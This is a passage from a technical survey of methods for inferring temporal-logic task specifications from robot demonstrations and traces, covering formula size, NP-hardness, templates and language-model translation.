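Rules in this grammar mention at most four propositions. With ten colours instead of four, the list would be about 40 times as long, which is still manageable. A list of tasks with ten ordered steps would be much longer, since ten events can occur in 3.6 million different orders.

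Later work relaxed some of these limits. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, reduced the time needed to score a specification from exponential to polynomial in the length of the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, dropped the fixed list and searched a very large class of automata. They still used only a few predefined propositions and left large alphabets to future work.

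### Assuming an efficient demonstrator

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, allow any formula up to a given size, although they have only successful demonstrations. They assume that the demonstrator does not waste much effort, so any possible trajectory that would have taken much less effort must violate the task. These trajectories give the learner negative examples without anyone having to demonstrate a failure.

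The learner uses Neider and Gavran's graph encoding, with a solver that also handles continuous quantities, such as the boundaries of a region. For a given number of nodes, the solver finds a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy. A planner then looks for a trajectory that satisfies the same formula at a much lower cost. If it finds one, this trajectory becomes a negative example and the solver looks for another formula. When no formula of the current size is left, the learner adds a node. If the planner always finds a lower-cost trajectory when one exists, the first formula for which it finds none has the smallest possible number of nodes. The planner used in the experiments on nonlinear systems did not guarantee this.

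In one experiment, a robot arm prepares a drink. It has to press the button on a tap, grasp the cup and bring it to the customer, and it must keep the cup level once it has grasped it. A person gave two demonstrations in virtual reality. There were six propositions, two of them for a second cup and a handover area that had nothing to do with the task. At 11 nodes the solver made three proposals, each of which took 30 minutes:

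1. The arm may visit the tap and the cup in either order, and must hold the cup level only from the moment it reaches the customer.
2. The order is still free, but the arm must hold the cup level from the grasp onwards.
3. The arm must visit the tap first, then the cup, then the customer, and hold the cup level from the grasp onwards.

The third proposal was correct. The planner had ruled out the others by finding more efficient trajectories, such as one that fetched the cup before going to the tap. The formula included neither irrelevant proposition, even though both demonstrations passed through the handover area.

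Eleven nodes were enough because Chou and colleagues added operators for "a before b" and "a from b onwards" and counted repeated parts once. With the standard operators, the formula's syntax tree has 18 nodes. But the "before" operator doesn't shorten formulas for long sequences. Ten ordered steps still need 29 nodes when repeated parts are counted once, as many as the subword formula.

A demonstration cannot reveal an ordering rule if the required order also gives the shortest route. In another experiment, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. After one demonstration, the learner did not infer that the coffee machine must come before the goal. It inferred this rule after a second demonstration on a different floor plan, where following the rule required a detour. The full formula, which also includes two obstacles, has 20 nodes when written with the standard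 operators.

### Logs of a robot with a draining battery

Ghiorzi and colleagues search all formulas in the logic, using logs of both successful and failed runs. Their humanoid robot takes an object from a person and carries it to a kitchen before its battery runs out. They describe the robot's state with 12 propositions: one for whether it is holding the object, three bits for the battery level and eight bits for its position on a 16 × 16 grid.

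In the first simulation, the smallest separating formula used two position bits and meant only that the robot eventually reaches the area around its destination. This is true of every successful run but does not explain why the others failed. Ghiorzi and colleagues removed these two bits by hand and ran the learner again. After 32 seconds it returned a formula of size 9:

F(x₃ ∧ X(y₁ ∧ (b₁ ∨ b₂)))

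Here x₃ and y₁ are position bits that roughly mark the kitchen area, and b₁ ∨ b₂ means the battery is at least a quarter full. The battery now appears in the explanation, but only because the researchers knew something was missing. With the real robot, they had a person refuse to hand over the object and obtained F grasp, which has size 2.

Their program usually ran out of memory when it had to search beyond size 12 to 14. Long logs were a separate problem, and the researchers stopped one run after 16 hours without a result. They then shortened the traces by up to a factor of 86 by deleting consecutive steps on which no proposition changed. In the shortened traces, X refers to the next change rather than the next measurement, so the formulas cannot express how long something lasts.

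Encoding positions as bits also makes formulas larger. A formula has to combine all eight position bits to specify one grid cell exactly, which takes at least 15 nodes. A person would call reaching that cell a single subgoal, but the formula for it is already larger than the size at which the program ran out of memory.

Ghiorzi and colleagues also compared their program with other exact learners. On two sets of synthetic samples from the MaxSAT study by Gaglione and colleagues, it was five orders of magnitude faster than a SAT-based learner. Their optimisations account for only one of those five orders of magnitude, so even plain enumeration would have been much faster than the solver. The program also beat SySLite, although SySLite considers only formulas that begin with G. All these samples had small solutions. A GPU version of the program was no faster, probably because it evaluated formulas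 with loops and branches, which Valizadeh and colleagues later replaced with bit shifts.

### How large the tasks were

The table lists the tasks by formula size. To make the sizes comparable, each is the number of syntax tree nodes in the formula when written with standard operators. Each operator that looks back in time counts as one node.

| Study and task | Data | Allowed formulas | Propositions | Size | Search time |
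|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atasever and colleagues: push a cube | a video and successful robot trajectories | proposals of a vision-language model | 11 | 8 (three-event formula) | no search |
| *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*: pick up and deliver | 16 traces labelled by a simulated teacher | all up to a size limit | 2 | 8 | 9 s on average for this size |
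| Ghiorzi and colleagues: carry an object | simulated successes and failures | all, smallest first | 10 after removing two | 9 | 32 s |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues: dry off before recharging | 5 demonstrations in a grid world | list of 930 rules | 4 | 10 | 95 s |
| Chou and colleagues: inspect a building with a drone | 4 simulated demonstrations | all with 12 nodes | 4 | 12 | 44 min |
| Chou and colleagues: prepare a drink | 2 human demonstrations in virtual reality | all, smallest first, with added operators | 6 | 18 | 90 min at the final size |
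| Shah and colleagues: set a table | 71 demonstrations by six people | conjunctions of three kinds of clauses | 17 | 63 | 10–90 min on a simpler task |

Only the formula for table setting has more than 29 nodes, the size of the formula for a task with ten ordered subgoals. It is that large because of its template, and the rules order only three of the eight pieces. No formula listed in the table orders more than three steps, and the longest sequence in the simulations by Shah and colleagues has four.

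Formula size alone is also a poor measure of how hard such a search is. For ten steps in a fixed order, the template formula has 364 nodes, because it needs ten clauses to require the steps and 45 to order them in pairs. But a learner restricted to single sequences of these ten steps only has to choose among 3.6 million possible orders. The subword formula for the same sequence has 29 nodes, but a learner without a template would have to choose among about 10²⁹ formulas of that size, even if it used only F, G, X, ∧ and ∨.

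People produced the demonstrations in only two of the seven rows, 73 in total. Sensors record their movements for the learner and can introduce the kind of errors that Fahim and colleagues try to tolerate. In every row, researchers chose in advance which propositions the learner could use. Chou and colleagues can adjust the boundaries of the region that a proposition describes, but they have to specify the number of propositions.

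*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) removes this requirement by learning a reward machine instead of a formula. A reward machine is a finite automaton whose states represent the stages of a task. The method infers both the automaton and the rule that assigns an event to each system state from recorded system states alone, so nobody has to define the events beforehand.

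## Does the hardness limit inference of long human tasks?

None of the demonstration studies above recovered a task with ten ordered steps, and NP-hardness looks like an obvious explanation. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A long task needs a large formula.
2. Finding the smallest formula that separates a sample is NP-hard, even with one positive trace and an alphabet of two or three letters.
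3. To infer a task reliably, a learner has to find the smallest formula.
4. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient method can reliably infer long human tasks from traces.

No published paper seems to argue in full that this hardness limits inference of long human tasks. Mascle and colleagues conclude from their hardness results that the field needs heuristics and approximation algorithms. Neider and Roy call minimality a crucial part of the learning problem. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., who infer tasks from expert demonstrations, name three difficulties, none of them NP-hardness: there are infinitely many possible tasks, nobody knows in advance what a task requires the agent to remember, and there is no gradient to guide the search.

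Whether the conclusion follows is also disputable, because NP-hardness concerns the worst-case sample and how the effort grows. For a fixed size of 29 nodes, trying every formula counts as polynomial, but an enumerator still fails at ten steps because there are about 10²⁹ candidates, too many to try. NP-hardness also implies that, unless P = NP, no cleverer method avoids such growth on every sample.

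### Long tasks and large formulas

A task can take a long time and still have a small formula. G(dirty → F clean) has five nodes, whether the task is to wash one plate or a hundred. Formula size grows with the number of different events that matter to the task. A formula that mentions ten propositions has at least 19 nodes, and requiring ten steps in order takes 29 nodes.

The vocabulary can change this count. If a sensor reports "tea served" as a single proposition, the formula F served is enough. But someone then has to define when tea counts as served, which moves part of the task from the formula into the proposition.

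### Which failed runs make the search hard

The reduction with F and ∧ uses one successful run, and for every failed run, the smallest formula must include at least one step that the failed run omitted. How hard it is to find this formula depends on which steps people leave out. The papers do not discuss this, but some answers follow from the reduction if formulas use only F and ∧ and all runs begin with the same idle step and keep to the same order.

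If every failed run stops early, all of them lack the last step. The smallest formula is then F applied to that step, such as F serve, and a learner finds it at once.

The problem also stays easy if every failed run skips one uninterrupted stretch of steps. Suppose three runs skip steps 2–4, 4–5 and 7–8. The learner takes the stretch that ends first and picks its last step, 4, which is also in the second stretch. It then picks 8 for the third stretch. The resulting formula, F(4 ∧ F 8), is minimal.

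Scattered omissions are harder. Even if each run omits only two steps, finding the smallest set of steps that includes at least one omission from every run is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. The search is still manageable when each run omits few steps. The learner can take any failed run, try adding each of its omitted steps to the formula, and repeat with a run that the chosen steps do not yet rule out. With at most d omissions per run and k steps in the formula, this search has at most d^k branches. For k = 10, that is 1,024 branches when d = 2 and about 10 million when d = 5.

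When failed runs omit events at random, the smallest formula that fits the examples can be easy to find but wrong. Suppose a kitchen has 50 recognisable events, of which ten matter. One successful run contains all 50, and each of 100 failed runs omits each event with probability 1/2. A set of four events rules out all the failed runs with probability (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. There are 230,300 such sets, which a computer can check quickly, and on average about 360 of them work. Sets of three almost never do. But fewer than one in a thousand sets of four contain only events that matter, so a set that works will almost always include some that don't.

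These are special cases, and no average-case analysis of LTL learning seems to exist. The open problems that Mascle and colleagues list include the until operator, infinite traces, approximation and parameterised complexity, but not typical samples. No one seems to have collected failed runs of household tasks to see which steps people omit. The traces used in the proofs for small alphabets have long blocks of alternating letters and look even less like everyday tasks.

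### Templates and bounded formulas

One way to avoid the search is to fix most of the formula in advance. Neider and Roy describe Texada, a tool from 2015 in which the user writes a template with question marks in place of propositions. With 20 propositions, a template such as G(? → X ?) has 400 completions, and a program can test them all.

Long sequences make the search hard again, because a template with ten question marks and 20 options for each has 20¹⁰ completions, or about 10 trillion. The polynomial-time result of Bordais and colleagues for a fixed number of binary operators has the same growth problem, since ten ordered steps need nine ∧'s. A template helps with a long task only if it also fixes most of the choices, for instance by naming the ten steps and leaving only their order open.

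The template may also be unable to express the task. With positive and negative traces, this may show up as a failure to find any formula, as it did for the GR(1) learner of Kouteili and colleagues on some specifications from outside its fragment. With only successful runs, there may be no such failure. Suppose someone wipes a table until it is clean, with three wipes in one run and five in another. The rule is "wipe U clean", but with a template for ordered steps, the learner can only return F(wipe ∧ F clean), which both runs satisfy. A robot that follows this formula may wipe once and then stop, as long as the table is clean at some later point.

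### Formulas that are not the smallest

The correct description of a task is not necessarily the smallest formula that fits the traces. A slightly larger formula might describe the task equally well or better.

Few algorithms are guaranteed to find a formula close to the smallest size. For formulas built from F ("eventually") and ∧ ("and"), the operators that describe ordered steps, no fast algorithm can always find one within a constant factor of the smallest size when the alphabet can grow, unless P = NP. Larger formulas also need more traces and are harder to read.

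In some settings, a learner can generalise without keeping its formulas small. *Learning definable hypotheses on trees* (2019) studies formulas that classify positions in a tree. These formulas have a bounded VC dimension, meaning they cannot label arbitrarily large sets of positions in every possible way, so any learner that returns a consistent one generalises once it has enough examples. LTL without a size limit has no such bound, because the catalogue formula can reproduce any labelling of any set of distinct traces.

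A better objection is that the smallest formula can be the wrong one to look for. Suppose the kitchen learner receives ten successful runs, each with the ten required events and a random half of the other 40. An irrelevant event appears in all ten runs with probability 1/1,024, so there is a 96% chance that the runs share only the required events. Listing these in order gives the intended formula of size 29 without search. The smallest separating formula typically mentions only four or five of the required events, which is enough to rule out the 100 failed runs.

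This calculation is an illustration, and it assumes that irrelevant events vary from run to run. If a cook always puts on an apron first, the inferred task would include putting on the apron. If events can repeat and their order varies, finding a long sequence that many runs share becomes hard again, as in the existence problem that Fortin and colleagues studied.

### Splitting a task into subtasks

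Exact enumeration can handle three ordered steps but not ten, which is a reason to split a long task into subtasks. Several robotics systems already work with subtasks. In *LEACL* (2026), a language model turns a goal into a sequence of single-action subtasks, and a second model writes a specification for each in PDDL, a language for planning problems. *BT-TL-DMPs* (2025) learns from demonstrations how to carry out individual manipulations, but the user must supply the temporal logic specification for the whole task. Neither system infers the division into subtasks from traces.

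A learner that has to find the division into subtasks itself faces another search. There are 156,849 ways to cut a single trace of 100 steps into four parts. A failed run also has only one label for the whole run, so the learner must decide which of the four subtask formulas should reject it. If one formula is responsible for each failure, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to assign 50 failed runs to the formulas. Separate labels for each subtask would remove this choice, but someone would have to provide them.

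Some rules also span several subtasks. If a cook cuts raw meat in one subtask and salad in a later one, the board needs washing in between:

G(meat → (¬salad U wash))

Each subtask can be done correctly while the whole run violates this rule. Simple safety conditions, such as G ¬spill, are less of a problem. G ¬spill holds on a run exactly when it holds on every part, so a learner can check each part separately.

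### Instructions and language models

People can also state the task directly. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* gives the example of LTLMoP, a 2010 system that accepts robot goals in structured English. Language models now translate much freer descriptions. In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), several models each propose an LTLf formula from a description and a library of propositions, then revise it after feedback. If there is no library, a language model writes one.

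A model can propose formulas and check them instead of running the search, and checking takes little compute. Evaluating a formula of size 29 on 100 traces of 100 steps takes 290,000 truth values. NP-hardness does not prevent a model or a person from guessing a good formula.

But a formula can pass the check and still be wrong. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 17 formulas. Its tool, Janaka, gives a language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) positive traces and a written explanation. If none of the model's formulas fits the traces well enough, Janaka replaces random parts of the best ones with holes, which a solver fills to improve the fit.

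One explanation was that a user who logs in (p) stays logged in (q) until the session expires (r) or the user logs out (s). GPT-4 proposed

F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s)))

Every trace satisfied this formula, but the researchers gave it only 0.75 out of 5 for how well it captured the intent. The implication is true at any step without a login, so one such step satisfies the whole formula. Janaka's repair, G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))), scored 4.25, but it still wrongly forbids a user from logging out and then staying away for a while.

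Fitting the traces better can even make the formula worse. In another case, opening a window or door should start a motion check that continues until the system identifies an intruder and later sounds an alarm. GPT-4's formula violated some traces and scored 3.75. The repaired formula satisfied all the traces but scored 2.50. It no longer requires an alarm if the motion check is on at the last step.

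Gupta and colleagues judged that 16 of the 17 final formulas expressed the intent. Much of this success came from the explanations, since GPT-4 produced hardly any useful formulas when it received only traces. Without the language model's proposals, Janaka's solver found none before the time limit, although the five target formulas printed in the paper have only 9 to 12 nodes. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its error rate is out of date. But even a stronger model cannot use the traces to detect a wrong formula that all of them satisfy.

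Descriptions can be ambiguous too. *nl2spec* (2023) gives the example of a requirement that, globally, two grants "do not hold at the same time until it is allowed". Its tool returns G(¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a), which forbids simultaneous grants at any step where permission is absent. Someone might instead mean that the first permission lifts the restriction permanently, which is written ¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a. *nl2spec* therefore translates the sentence in parts that a person can inspect and correct.

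*LTLGuard* (2026) measures separately whether a model's output is valid LTL and whether it is equivalent to the expected formula. Testing equivalence is much closer to what a user wants to know than testing agreement with some traces, but it requires someone to have already written the correct formula.

### If the smallest formula were free

A learner can miss the intended task because it lacks the computing power to find the formula, or because the traces do not determine which formula is right. NP-hardness concerns only computing power. A machine that could instantly find a smallest separating formula would still return F serve for the runs that stop early. For the 100 random failures, it would return one of about 360 four-event formulas, nearly all of which mention irrelevant events.

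In an even simpler example from Gupta and colleagues, p holds at all three steps of the only trace, so G p, F p and p ∧ X p ∧ X X p all fit it. Learners often choose the simplest such formula. Gupta and colleagues argue that the designer's explanation is a better guide because it contains information that the trace lacks.

Better traces can also supply the missing information. Suppose a teacher provides one successful run, ten failed runs that each omit one required step, and nine failed runs that each swap two neighbouring steps. These 20 traces are enough to make the intended subword formula the smallest separating formula, if the earlier assumptions about order and operators hold apart from the swaps. Each omission forces a step into the formula, and each swap forces two steps into the right order.

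Random failures are far less informative. Even if successful runs have excluded every irrelevant event, the smallest formula includes all ten steps only when, for each step, some failed run omits that step and none of the other nine. If each step is missing from a run with probability 1/2, the run omits only a given step with probability 1/1,024. Covering all ten steps takes about 3,000 failed runs on average. A faster algorithm would not reduce this number, because with fewer runs a smaller formula often fits the sample too.

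Some theory covers which formulas a small set of examples can identify. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022) studies sets of examples that only one query in a given class fits, up to equivalence. For queries built from "eventually" and ∧, up to a given nesting depth, polynomially many negative examples are always enough to exclude every query that does not imply the intended one. If identifying a query takes more than polynomially many examples, the extra ones must be positive examples, which exclude queries that are too strict. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Queries Mediated by an Ontology* (2023) extends this work to settings with background knowledge, in some cases only for queries up to a fixed depth. Someone who demonstrates a task without knowing this theory has no particular reason to produce a set of examples that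 identifies the intended formula.

How much the missing information matters depends on what the formula is for. F serve may be enough to classify future runs by the same cook if that cook fails only by stopping early. But researchers also use LTLf formulas to guide or constrain policies in reinforcement learning, as Bathie and colleagues note. A robot rewarded for satisfying F serve can earn the reward without carrying out the first nine steps, unless serving physically depends on them.

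A learner can at least report how much uncertainty the traces leave about the formula. Shah and colleagues compute a probability distribution over formulas, which measures the learner's confidence when it classifies a new demonstration. In the kitchen example, a learner that kept all 360 or so four-event formulas could detect that they classify a new run differently and flag it for a person to label.
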